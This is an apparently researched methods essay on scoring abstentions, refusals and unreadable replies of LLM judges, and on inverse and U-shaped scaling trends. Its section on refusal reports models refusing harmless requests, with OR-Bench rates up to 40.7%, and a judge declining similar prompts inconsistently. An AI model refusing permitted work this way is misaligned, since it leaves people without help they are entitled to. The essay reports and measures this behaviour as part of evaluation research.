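A judge gives no verdict when it refuses a question, calls it a tie, says it doesn't know, reaches its token limit, or replies in a form the scoring program can't read. Small and large models often differ in how frequently this happens, so the rule for scoring non-answers can create or hide a trend across model size.

### Three ways to score an abstention

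An abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy over all questions, but as a right answer in the hallucination rate, which is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Accuracy on answered questions excludes abstentions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models that these scores rank differently.

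| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 99% | 90% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate | 0.05% | 8% |

The first model does better on two of the three scores, although it answers very few questions. The second might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers, so none of the scores shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain. A model could even lower its hallucination rate by declining questions at random.

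The same conflict between accuracy and error rate occurs with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

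### Two judges of arguments

The choice of score determines the trend in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). The study compares two of Google's Gemma 4 models as judges of 15,000 pairs of arguments. Crowdworkers' ratings determine which argument in each pair is better. The larger judge has 31 billion parameters, and the smaller one, which the researchers call 4B, has 8 billion, of which 4.5 billion count as effective.

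Each judge saw every pair of arguments in both orders. The researchers call a pair resolved if the judge preferred the same argument both times. The smaller judge left 33.5% of pairs unresolved and the larger one 10.7%. The two judges were almost equally accurate on the pairs they resolved. The first and last rows of this table follow from those published figures.

| Unresolved pairs | 4B judge | 31B judge | Change |
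|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 52.2% | 71.8% | +19.6 points |
| Left out | 78.5% | 80.4% | +1.9 points |
| Count as successes | 85.7% | 82.5% | −3.2 points |

Depending on the measure, the same verdicts therefore show judgement quality rising steeply with model size, barely changing, or falling slightly. The fall appears because the larger judge gives more verdicts and so more wrong ones, 17.5 per 100 pairs compared with 14.3 for the smaller judge.

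The first and last rows are also worst-case bounds. If a judge gives a verdict on a share c of the questions and is right on a share a of those, its accuracy on all questions must satisfy:

c × a ≤ accuracy ≤ c × a + (1 − c)

The lower bound counts every missing verdict as wrong, and the upper bound counts every one as right. Here the bounds are 52.2% to 85.7% for the smaller judge and 71.8% to 82.5% for the larger. Without further assumptions, the larger judge could be up to 30 points better or up to 14 points worse, even before allowing for sampling error.

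Knowing why the verdicts are missing narrows these ranges greatly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call every unresolved pair an abstention, but the smaller judge declared a tie on only 3.6% of pairs and the larger on 0.4%. The rest were position flips, where the judge's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped. If such a pair is judged only once, in random order, the verdict is right half the time.

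If flips count as half right and only ties are left unknown, accuracy is 67.2% to 70.8% for the smaller judge and 77.0% to 77.4% for the larger. The larger judge leads by 6 to 10 points, mostly because it is more consistent. Some of that consistency may come from lower random variation rather than less sensitivity to order, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7 and could have changed some verdicts without a swap.

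### Each judge answers different questions

Leaving unanswered questions out of the score favours a judge that skips more of the hard ones, just as leaving out unfinished answers does. For example, if each judge receives 50 easy pairs and 50 hard ones, a judge that skips more of the hard pairs is scored on an easier set.

| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs, right out of answered | 45 of 50 (90%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
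| Hard pairs, right out of answered | 5 of 10 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All answered pairs | 50 of 60 (83%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The large judge is more accurate on both easy and hard pairs, but its overall accuracy is lower because half of its verdicts are on hard pairs.

Discarding flipped verdicts causes the same problem in ordinary studies of judges. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) asked five models which of two answers about a long text was better, and kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. The more capable models lost fewer verdicts. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that each judge's accuracy therefore covers a somewhat different set of pairs, which probably understates the advantage of the larger judges.

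In the study of argument judges, this kind of selection seems weak. The smaller judge flipped on 35.1% of pairs that humans rated almost equally and on 22.7% of pairs with a clear winner. The larger judge's rates were 16.6% and 2.6%. With flipped pairs excluded, the share of close pairs that remained was about 85% of the share of clear pairs that remained for both judges, so the two sets had a similar mix of close and clear pairs. The pairs may still have differed in other kinds of difficulty.

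A simple remedy is to compare the judges only on questions that both answered. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this when they checked whether extra training had changed the smaller judge. The training rewarded the judge for writing arguments that the model itself rated as good. Afterwards, it left 47.3% of pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%. On the 6,433 pairs that both versions resolved, the judge was no more accurate after training (82.2%) than before (82.4%).

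This comparison is fair, but it covers only 43% of the pairs, and those pairs are easier than average. The untrained judge scored 82.4% on them, compared with 78.5% on all the pairs it resolved. With many models, the shared set can be much smaller.

### Asking for an answer every time

Another remedy is a forced-choice condition, in which the prompt forbids abstaining. This yields answers from all models to the same questions, including those they would otherwise have skipped. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked open models factual questions both with and without permission to abstain. Under one of the prompts that allowed abstaining, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 150 correct answers.

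Forcing a verdict suits a scientist's question better than a buyer's, because a company that lets a judge model pass difficult cases to a person also needs to know how the model behaves when it may abstain. Some models will refuse even when told not to, and banning ties doesn't prevent a model from changing its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped.

When experimenters allow abstention, small changes in how they word the option can have a large effect. Moon added a line telling models to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain". Across 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. It also reversed the difference between two sizes of Qwen3.

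| Share of questions declined | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 6% | 17% |
| With the added line | 91% | 66% |

The larger model abstains more often than the smaller one under one prompt and less often under the other. An experiment therefore has to offer the option to abstain in more than one way to support a claim that abstention rises or falls with model size.

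### Comparing judges at equal coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes as a model answers more questions. To draw one, researchers collect an answer to every question along with a confidence score, such as the probability the model gives to its verdict. The curve starts with the most confident answers and adds the rest in order of decreasing confidence. Researchers can compare two models' risk at the same coverage, or the areas under their curves, where a smaller area is better.

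Risk at a given coverage depends on how often the model would be wrong if it answered everything (e) and on the share of its withheld answers that would have been wrong (w). With coverage c, the withheld answers remove (1 − c) × w from the errors, and the rest are spread over the answered questions:

risk = (e − (1 − c) × w) / c

If a model withholds answers at random, w equals e and the risk stays at e. Here are two invented judges that each answer half the questions.

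| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when answering everything (e) | 40% | 25% |
| Withheld answers that were wrong (w) | 60% | 40% |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 20% | 10% |

The large judge has the lower risk at equal coverage. Most of its advantage already exists when both judges answer everything, so the lower risk doesn't by itself show that the large judge is better at recognising its own mistakes.

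Zhang and colleagues derived a more general version of this formula to study models trained to abstain. They compared one training method, TruthRL, with simply withholding the original model's least confident answers, at the same coverage. The comparison used three models and three sets of factual questions. When a basic confidence score determined which answers to withhold, 59% of those withheld were wrong. This rose to 85% with a stronger score, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had answered 84% wrongly. TruthRL still had a lower risk on average, mainly because the training had also improved its answers.

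The choice of confidence score can create an apparent difference in the models' ability to abstain. If a score happens to work better for large models than for small ones, the curves will exaggerate the effect of size. Trying two different scores is a useful check.

A curve only requires confidence scores to rank answers correctly, but a fixed cutoff, such as answering whenever confidence exceeds 75%, also requires the scores to be accurate. Moon adjusted models' confidence on one set of factual questions and applied a 75% cutoff to another set. Under a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.75 for abstaining, the models scored worse than if they had always abstained.

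### Putting a price on errors

Comparing judges at equal coverage doesn't tell a company which one to buy if they will run at different coverages. That depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong verdict loses L points. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is higher than:

t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, for example, makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Ordinary accuracy sets the penalty to 0, so guessing never lowers the score.

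If the company asks in both orders and treats every unresolved pair as an abstention, the rule gives the smaller argument judge a score of 52.2 − 14.3L per 100 pairs and the larger one 71.8 − 17.5L, where L is the number of points lost per mistake. The smaller judge scores higher only when L is above about 6. But its score falls below zero when L passes 3.7, and the larger judge's does when L passes 4.1, so above 6 the company would do better using neither. The larger judge is therefore the better choice whenever either is worth using. The worst-case bounds couldn't establish this because they didn't include a value for a missing verdict.

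Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, much as exam instructions do. A good model should then guess when there is no penalty and abstain more as the penalty rises. They tested four frontier models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Moon, the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

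Moon's smaller models barely responded to the threshold. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the average abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points when it should have risen. A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model adjusts to the stakes, so researchers should test at least two thresholds and check whether its behaviour changes.

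### Whether larger models abstain better

The broadest test of abstention is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covers 20 models and 20 datasets. It contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the question is about its drug dose. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

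Size made almost no difference to average recall across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training a model to reason lowered recall by 24% on average, and recall fell even on mathematics and science questions. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, but each pair consists of a reasoning model and the model it was made from.

Measurement error may hide a modest effect of model size on abstention scores. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that scores on the benchmark changed by only a few points between models of 4 and 32 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model decided which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. An audit in the paper also found many labels hard to defend, and the researchers think this noise shrinks the differences between training methods.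 They also argue that abstention depends more on what a model learns to distinguish than on its size.

On a newer benchmark, *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), how often models abstain changes a lot with model size, but not steadily. Jung and Gonen made up names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and checked that none of them appeared in a huge collection of web text. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. They counted any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination. The averages below, calculated from the published results, give equal weight to each type of question for terms and for named entities.

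| Model | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 21% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 18% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 8% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 22% |

In the Qwen3 family, the rise occurs between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Post-training also changes between those sizes, so size may not be the cause. The Llama result makes it less likely that the Qwen recipe explains the whole rise, but it covers only two sizes.

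A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it abstains often on questions of all kinds. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B abstained most reliably on invented concepts, but they tended to abstain more on common, real ones too. A benchmark made up only of questions that a model should decline rewards it for declining everything, just as ordinary accuracy rewards always guessing, so a fair test also needs questions that the model should answer.

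### Refusal and model family

Safety training also leads models to refuse requests they treat as harmful, and how often they refuse depends heavily on the developer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on four sets of prompts and measured how often each refused harmless requests. On OR-Bench, whose prompts look dangerous but are harmless, refusal rates among 7-billion-parameter models ranged from 0.04% for Mistral to 40.7% for Airavata, an Indian model.

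Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal is more stable within model families than across them, even as models grow. Their results support this better for Qwen than for Llama.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Harmless requests refused, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 11.1% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.8% | 3.3% |
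| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.3% | 3.4% |

Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench fell by two thirds between two generations of the same size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama refuses about as rarely as the largest Qwen. The researchers' test for a difference between the two families was also inconclusive (p = 0.07). Family and generation both matter, and anyone comparing Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.3 70B could easily mistake the effect of newer post-training for an effect of size.

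Refusal is a confound in any panel that mixes model families. If most of the small models come from cautious developers and most of the large ones from permissive developers, counting refusals as errors will make the large models look like better judges even if their verdicts are no better. Comparing different sizes within one family avoids most of this problem, and reporting each model's refusal rate lets readers check for any remaining effect.

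The audit used ordinary requests, but models also refuse when they act as judges. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to label a person's behaviour as good or bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined on ethical grounds in some situations but not in others, even though the prompts were similar. Leaving out its refusals would therefore remove particular kinds of question rather than a random sample.

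### Output the program cannot read

Llama 2 13B also had a high share of missing verdicts in that study, but for a different reason. It often added long explanations containing both "good" and "bad", so the program couldn't tell which word was the verdict, though a person might have been able to. Counting such replies as refusals would make a model with poor formatting look cautious, much as the avoidant label did for base models in the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues.

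Unreadable output is usually more common in small models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a simple pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in models' replies to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Family | Unreadable replies by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| EuroLLM | 1.7 billion: 83.0%; 9 billion: 11.8%; 22 billion: 7.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 1 billion: 11.2%; 3 billion: 2.0%; 7 billion: 1.1% |
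| Gemma 3 | 1 billion: 12.5%; 4 billion: 6.2%; 12 billion: 4.9%; 27 billion: 3.6% |
| Apertus | 8 billion: 4.9%; 70 billion: 21.2% |

If unreadable replies count as errors, the smallest EuroLLM model can't score above 17%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of EuroLLM's apparent improvement with size could then come from formatting. The problem can also affect the larger model, as it does in Apertus.

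Other scoring rules make small models look too good. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer programs. One with 1.5 billion parameters gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, because its replies often went on without ending. It still scored well on Kendall's τ, which was calculated by treating each unreadable reply as a tie. On a measure that counted unreadable replies as failures, it did worse than chance.

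Researchers can prevent many of these failures by restricting the model's output to a fixed format. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends this after about 24% of one judge's replies were unreadable, compared with almost none of another's. The researchers had caused this by limiting reasoning to 128 tokens. But a format that permits only "A" or "B" forces a verdict from a judge that would have refused. A third option for "no verdict" keeps refusals visible, although Moon's results suggest that naming the option will make some models use it far more often.

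When unreadable replies remain, researchers can recalculate the result under different assumptions about them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often four judges changed their verdict when the safety policy they were applying was reworded. Three gave readable replies throughout, but one version of Gemini failed to do so on 153 of 735 comparisons. The paper therefore reports two figures for that model, one leaving out the failures and one counting each as a changed verdict. Counting each failure as an unchanged verdict would give a lower figure than either. If a size trend keeps its direction both when all failures count as changed verdicts and when all count as unchanged, unreadable output can't have produced it.

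## Trends that fall or reverse with scale

On some tasks, larger models score lower even when refusals and unreadable output cannot be the cause. Many of these tests offer a few fixed options and count the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so every model has a readable answer to every question.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to supply at least 300 questions and results for several sizes of GPT-3. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so nobody could win just by collecting questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. The largest model in the contest was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters.

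Eleven of the 99 entries won a third prize. None won a higher prize, mostly because the entries didn't convincingly show that the failures would matter in practice. The organisers had people check the answer keys, since a true-or-false test with its labels switched would almost certainly produce a falling trend. In every task, people agreed with the keys on at least 98% of the questions they checked.

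McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of inverse scaling.

| Proposed cause | Example task | What larger models tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory overrides the instruction | End the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | Choose "fonder" |
| The model imitates human mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answer "no" |
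| An easier task distracts from the real one | A beagle is not a type of what: dog or pigeon? | Choose "dog", as if "not" were missing |
| Correct examples suggest a wrong rule | Decide whether someone was right to take a bet | Judge the bet by its outcome |

These explanations came after the results, and some of the tasks can't test them well. In the task about John's pet, the correct answer to every question is "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" gets full marks. Most models scored close to either 100% or 0%. The fall may therefore show only that larger models default to a different answer, not that they reason worse.

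### Hindsight neglect

Hindsight neglect, the betting task, is the task most relevant to judgement. Michaelov and Bergen found that Pythia models also got worse at it during training. Each prompt gives ten bets with correct verdicts, followed by the bet to judge. The table shows two of the examples and a final question. Expected value is the average result of taking the same bet many times.

| | Possible loss | Possible gain | Expected value | Outcome | Right decision? |
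|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 91% chance of $900 | 9% chance of $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| Example | 30% chance of $5 | 70% chance of $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Final question | 94% chance of $50 | 6% chance of $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

In the final question, the expected value is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.70, so taking the bet was a mistake even though the person won. But all ten examples fit both the rule of approving bets with a positive expected value and the rule of approving bets that paid off, so only the final question distinguishes the two.

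The smallest models scored about 50%, as guessing would, and accuracy fell below that at around 10²² operations of training compute. A model can't score far below 50% without using something in the question. The larger models had apparently learned to read the outcome and copy the pattern in the examples, while the smaller ones had learned neither. Adding questions in which good bets win and bad bets lose would test this, since a model that follows the outcome should get nearly all of them right.

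A researcher could accidentally create the same problem in a judge's prompt. If the better argument is also the longer one in every example in the prompt, a model good at finding patterns may learn to prefer length. A weaker model may miss the pattern and so look like the better judge on pairs where the shorter argument is better.

### What happened with larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest model, with 540 billion parameters, used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance on six tasks became U-shaped, falling and then rising with model size. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy on the remaining one rose with every step in size. The table shows accuracy on four tasks and the average across the ten tasks scored by accuracy,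 calculated from the published results. In Redefine, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, for example by setting π to 462, and the model has to use the new meaning.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Negated questions (the beagle) | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Famous quotes with a new ending | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
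| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Average of ten tasks | 52.7% | 36.5% | 40.3% | 55.9% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor. This explanation fits hindsight neglect well, but they call it speculative and didn't test it.

The label "U-shaped" covers quite different results. The largest model is much better than the smallest on hindsight neglect, but it is still worse than the smallest on four of the six U-shaped tasks. McKenzie and colleagues object to the label on these grounds for three of them, including the negated questions and the quotes. The left end of each U is also doubtful evidence about the effect of size, because the smallest PaLM model was trained on only 40 billion tokens of text and the others on 780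 billion.

With only four models, a single score can change the apparent shape of the trend. In an earlier version of the paper, Wei and colleagues accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on two tasks, so the trend on the negated questions did not look U-shaped.

### Worked examples and written reasoning

Wei and colleagues then added one worked example to each prompt. Accuracy on the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat with scale, but the choice of example mattered. In one of these tasks, the model must break a repeating pattern of symbols. The largest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 24.4% when each question came with a different, randomly chosen example, but only to 0.2% when every question came with the same one.

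Adding step-by-step reasoning to the example helped more than giving the answer alone on two of the tasks. On hindsight neglect, accuracy rose with model size from 54.9% to 97.1%, and on the negated questions the largest model reached 89.0%. But reasoning lowered accuracy on a task about rounding numbers to significant figures, where the largest model scored 72.8% when the example gave only the answer and 32.5% when it included reasoning.

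The test with reasoning required models to write out their answers, and the program accepted only exact matches. On the task of copying a sentence without correcting its mistakes, the smallest model's accuracy dropped from 96.1% to 0.8%. The model could probably still do the task but not in the required form, so some of the improvement with size under this prompt may come from better formatting.

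GPT-4 reversed some trends and continued others. On hindsight neglect, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. It also scored almost perfectly on the question about John's pet. But on the famous quotes, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 is simply a larger model in the same series, since OpenAI hasn't published its size and may have changed much else.

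### Predicting beyond the largest model

Extrapolating the hindsight neglect trend from Gopher would have led someone to predict that larger models would do very badly, and the next generation of models would have proved that prediction wrong. The contest made such surprises more likely because it rewarded tasks on which accuracy fell across the available models, which favoured tasks whose turning point lay near or beyond the largest of them. On some winning tasks, accuracy had already begun to rise again in some of the contest's models. For example, DeepMind's models showed signs of a U-shape on the task of copying a sentence without correcting its mistakes.

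Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In another prizewinning task, models must repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying the command it contains, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, as models learned to follow the examples, and then declined as they began to obey the command inside the sentence.

A size trend is good evidence only for the range of models that the researcher tested. Merrill and colleagues found that long-range forecasts got worse up to the most capable model in their panel, but the decline may not continue in more capable models.

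### Problems chosen because large models failed

The contest organisers checked each falling trend on models that the entrants hadn't used. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) looked for falling trends in ordinary benchmarks without such a check. Hakim gave 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. He counted a problem as inverse scaling if models with up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate on average than models with 70 billion or more. The small models led by an average of 28.4 percentage points on the 115 problems (7.7%) that met this definition.

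The gap is exaggerated because the same answers were used to select the problems and to measure the gap. Hakim notes that all 115 problems favour small models and treats this as a sign that the effect is systematic, but the selection rule guarantees that every selected problem favours them.

Chance alone can make small models appear well ahead of large ones on some problems. Suppose ten small models each have a 70% chance of solving any problem, and five large models each have a 90% chance. The large models are better by 20 points on every problem, so there is no inverse scaling. The small models will still have the higher average on about 10% of problems. On a set of 1,485 problems, they would appear to lead on about 155, by an average of 17 points.

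Shared mistakes make this worse. If the five large models are so closely related that they behave like two independent ones, the small models do better on about 16% of problems, by an average of 27 points. Many of Hakim's models are versions of Llama, so shared mistakes are likely. A gap of 28 points on selected problems is therefore no evidence that the 115 reversals are real, though the calculation doesn't show that all of them are luck.

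A fair estimate needs answers that played no part in choosing the problems. In the invented example, if the researcher gives the 155 selected problems to new models with the same abilities, the large ones lead by 20 points again. Three kinds of new data can serve this purpose:

- **Held-out models.** The researcher selects problems using some model families and measures the gap in others. Splitting one family between the two groups would leave shared mistakes in both.
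- **Fresh answers.** The same models answer again, with some randomness or a reworded question. Hakim's models always chose the most probable next token, so asking the identical question again would mostly reproduce the same answer.
- **New problems.** If the selected problems have something in common, the researcher writes more of that kind and tests the trend on those.

### The experiment with length limits

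Hakim suggests that large models fail on these problems because they write too much, which leads to mistakes. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems again to three small and four large models under several prompts. The standard prompt set no length limit, while the brief prompt did, such as 50 words for a mathematics problem.

| | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
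| Standard prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief prompt | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

This design is better than the earlier search because it changes only the prompt and keeps the models and problems the same. The manipulation worked, shortening the large models' typical answer from 197 tokens to 78. On the mathematics and science-knowledge problems, the large models overtook the small ones.

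The selection of problems still affects the result, because the study used problems that large models had failed and small ones had solved under the standard prompt. Retrying these problems with any new prompt should, on average, raise the large models' scores and lower the small models' scores. The results show this pattern, so some of the 26-point gain could have come from rewording the prompt, even without a length limit.

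There is also some evidence against this explanation. On reading comprehension, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points, although selection alone should have reduced it there too. A third prompt, which asked only for the final answer, shortened the large models' answers further but lowered accuracy in both groups, so shorter answers aren't always better.

The reversals come from at most 13 problems in mathematics and 11 in science knowledge, which is too few to establish much. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's cutoff for large models. Hakim acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they tend to write too much, and therefore calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

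Two additions would make the experiment much stronger. The first is a prompt that rewords the request without limiting the answer's length, which would measure how much a second try helps. The second is a test of the length limit on all 1,485 problems, because a limit that helps on 115 of them may hurt performance on the rest. The experiment makes it plausible that long answers hurt some large models' performance on some problems, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

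### Reversals in models that read images

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) searched for reversals in models that take both images and text. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions, divided into subtasks such as reassembling an image or comparing several views of a scene. Within each family, they compared every pair of models on every subtask with at least 20 questions.

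A comparison counted as a reversal if the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one. There were reversals in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%.

The number of reversals is weak evidence by itself. In 133 of the 375 cases, the smaller model's lead was significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests. A lead of fewer than five questions can't reach that level, so these 133 are all the significant reversals among the 10,434 comparisons, or 1.3%. If the models in every pair were equally good, luck could produce a rate of up to 5%. Saxena and colleagues call these tests exploratory because they used the same answers to select the cases.

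The strongest reversals are much harder to attribute to chance. On the jigsaw subtask, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model got 45 questions right that the 30-billion one got wrong, and the reverse happened only nine times. If the two models were equally good, the chance of a split at least this favourable to the smaller one would be about 1 in 2.7 million, which is low even after allowing for the 10,434 comparisons searched. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters, but the 4-billion model also beat the dense 32-billion one by almost as much (44 to 11). Another subtask, which requires reasoning about several views of a scene, produced reversals in all four model families.

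Reversals were rarer between models that differed greatly in size. Between the smallest and largest models in three of the families, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 9 of 666 comparisons. Most accuracy curves with a reversal went up and down instead of falling steadily. Models within a family can also differ in training data, post-training and the part that processes images. The study therefore shows that some released models are worse at particular tasks than smaller models in the same family, but not that size is the reason.

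Saxena and colleagues then repeated all 375 comparisons with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Result with step-by-step reasoning | Cases |
|---|---|
| Smaller model still led by at least five questions | 96 |
| Trend reversed in favour of the larger model | 101 |
| Other results | 178 |

The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. Much of the change came from the smaller models, which lost accuracy in 251 of the 375 cases, so the drop does not by itself show that reasoning fixed most of the reversals. As in Hakim's experiment, leads that the researchers had selected for being large should shrink on a second try, regardless of the new prompt.

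The 96 remaining cases are more convincing because they passed a second check. More than 40% of cases passed it on tests of visual perception, compared with about 8% on the main set of university-level questions. Reasoning in words may help less when the mistake comes from misreading the image. The researchers also reordered the answer options for the six strongest cases on one of the perception tests, and the smaller model still did better than the larger one in every order.

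### Why a significant bend is not a U

When a trend seems to fall and then rise, researchers often fit a quadratic curve:

accuracy = a + bx + cx²

Some researchers fit a quadratic to accuracy, with x as the logarithm of model size, and report a U-shape if c, the coefficient on x², is positive and statistically significant. But a significant c shows only that the trend bends. Accuracy that falls and then levels off can also produce a positive, significant c. A quadratic can't level off, so the fitted curve eventually rises even if accuracy doesn't.

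Suppose five models, each four times the size of the one before, have the accuracies in this invented example.

| Parameters | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion | 256 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 60% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Fitted quadratic curve | 79% | 62% | 52% | 48% | 51% |

Measured accuracy never rises, but the fitted curve rises by three points at the end. The term c is significant (p = 0.03), so a researcher who relied on it would report a U-shape that isn't in the data.

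*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed a published survey whose quadratic curve suggested that employees are most creative with moderate use of AI. The apparent decline among heavy users came from a steep rise among light users, who made up much more of the data. It disappeared when Simonsohn left out the lightest users. The abstract of *Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) reports that a curve that always rises but flattens, such as a logarithm, can produce a false U-shape in as many as 100% of samples. Studies of scale are especially prone to this error because accuracy often flattens as models approach a perfect score.

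### The two-lines test

Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, proposes testing for a U-shaped trend by fitting one straight line to the smaller models and another to the larger ones. The trend counts as U-shaped only if the first line falls significantly and the second rises significantly. The lines don't need to describe the trend perfectly, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. They must be free not to meet, because joining them lets the data on one side change the slope on the other.

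The hard part is deciding where to divide the models. According to its documentation, *twolines*, a program that runs the test, first fits a flexible curve and finds its lowest point, or its highest for an upside-down U. It then shifts the breakpoint so that the weaker line gets more data and the stronger one gets less, which Simonsohn calls the Robin Hood procedure. Finally, it fits the two lines. After a reader found a case with about 20% false positives, Simonsohn added standard errors that allow for different amounts of noise on each side of the breakpoint.

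In the invented example, a line through the last three models falls by one point per step, so the two-lines test finds no U shape. In the survey about creativity, the same test gave p = 0.81.

Trying every possible breakpoint and keeping the one that fits best too often finds a bend where none exists, according to *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models* (2014). This is another form of selecting by outcome, and a researcher can avoid it by choosing the breakpoint in one model family and testing the slopes in another.

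Both tests need more model sizes than most ladders have. A quadratic curve has three adjustable numbers and can fit any three points exactly, so three sizes leave no data to estimate the noise. Two separate lines have four adjustable numbers, so they need at least five sizes.

| Test | Sizes it always fits exactly | Fewest sizes that allow a test | Sizes with two to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 4 | 5 |
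| Two lines | 4 | 5 | 6, with three on each side |

These minimums assume one score per size, and they are far too low for a reliable test. With one residual degree of freedom, an estimate has to be at least 12.7 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, and with two, at least 4.3 times. The two-lines test needs many more than six sizes, especially because the corrected standard errors are unreliable in small samples. Four PaLM models are too few for this test, so the label "U-shaped" describes their scores but isn't a test result.

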